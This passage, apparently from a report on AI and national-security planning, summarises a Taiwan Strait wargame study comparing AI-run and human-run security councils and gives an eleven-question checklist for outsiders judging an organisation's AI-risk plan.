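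An AI can also affect how opponents behave. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) describes a team playing China against two American security councils, one run by AI and one by people. The team attacked two Taiwanese island groups against the AI council, which had signalled that it wanted to avoid confrontation, but backed down against the human council, which seemed readier to fight. The result comes from a single comparison in which Americans played China.

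Running a model a thousand times gives a precise estimate of what that model does, but a president might act quite differently. Planners can still use models before people play a scenario, to rehearse it cheaply, find gaps in its rules and suggest moves that nobody had considered.

### A checklist for outsiders

Someone outside a lab or government usually can't see the details of its plan, but can ask questions whose answers don't help an attacker:

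1. Which opponents should the plan stop, and which does it leave to someone else?
2. What finding would make its authors withdraw their main claim, and who is looking for it?
3. Where is the list of assumptions, and who checks each one? Nguyen, in *Scaling Intelligence*, recommends a written register that a company's board reviews every year and updates whenever an assumption lapses.
4. Who can stop the system at three in the morning without asking permission, and when did they last practise?
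5. Which first steps are safe to take before anyone knows whether the cause is a rival, a criminal or an AI system?
6. What evidence would lower the plan's estimate of the threat, as well as raise it?
7. How would the plan look to a rival who assumed the worst?
8. Which promises by others does it rely on, and how would anyone discover a breach?
9. Does it depend on a developer's own account of its model?
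10. Who could misuse the powers it creates, and when do those powers expire?
11. Who attacked the plan, who chose them, and what changed afterwards?

When an outsider questions the plan, a date, a job title or a specific change is a better answer than an assurance that the matter is under review. If the planners say that testing changed nothing, the outsider should ask to speak to the testers.
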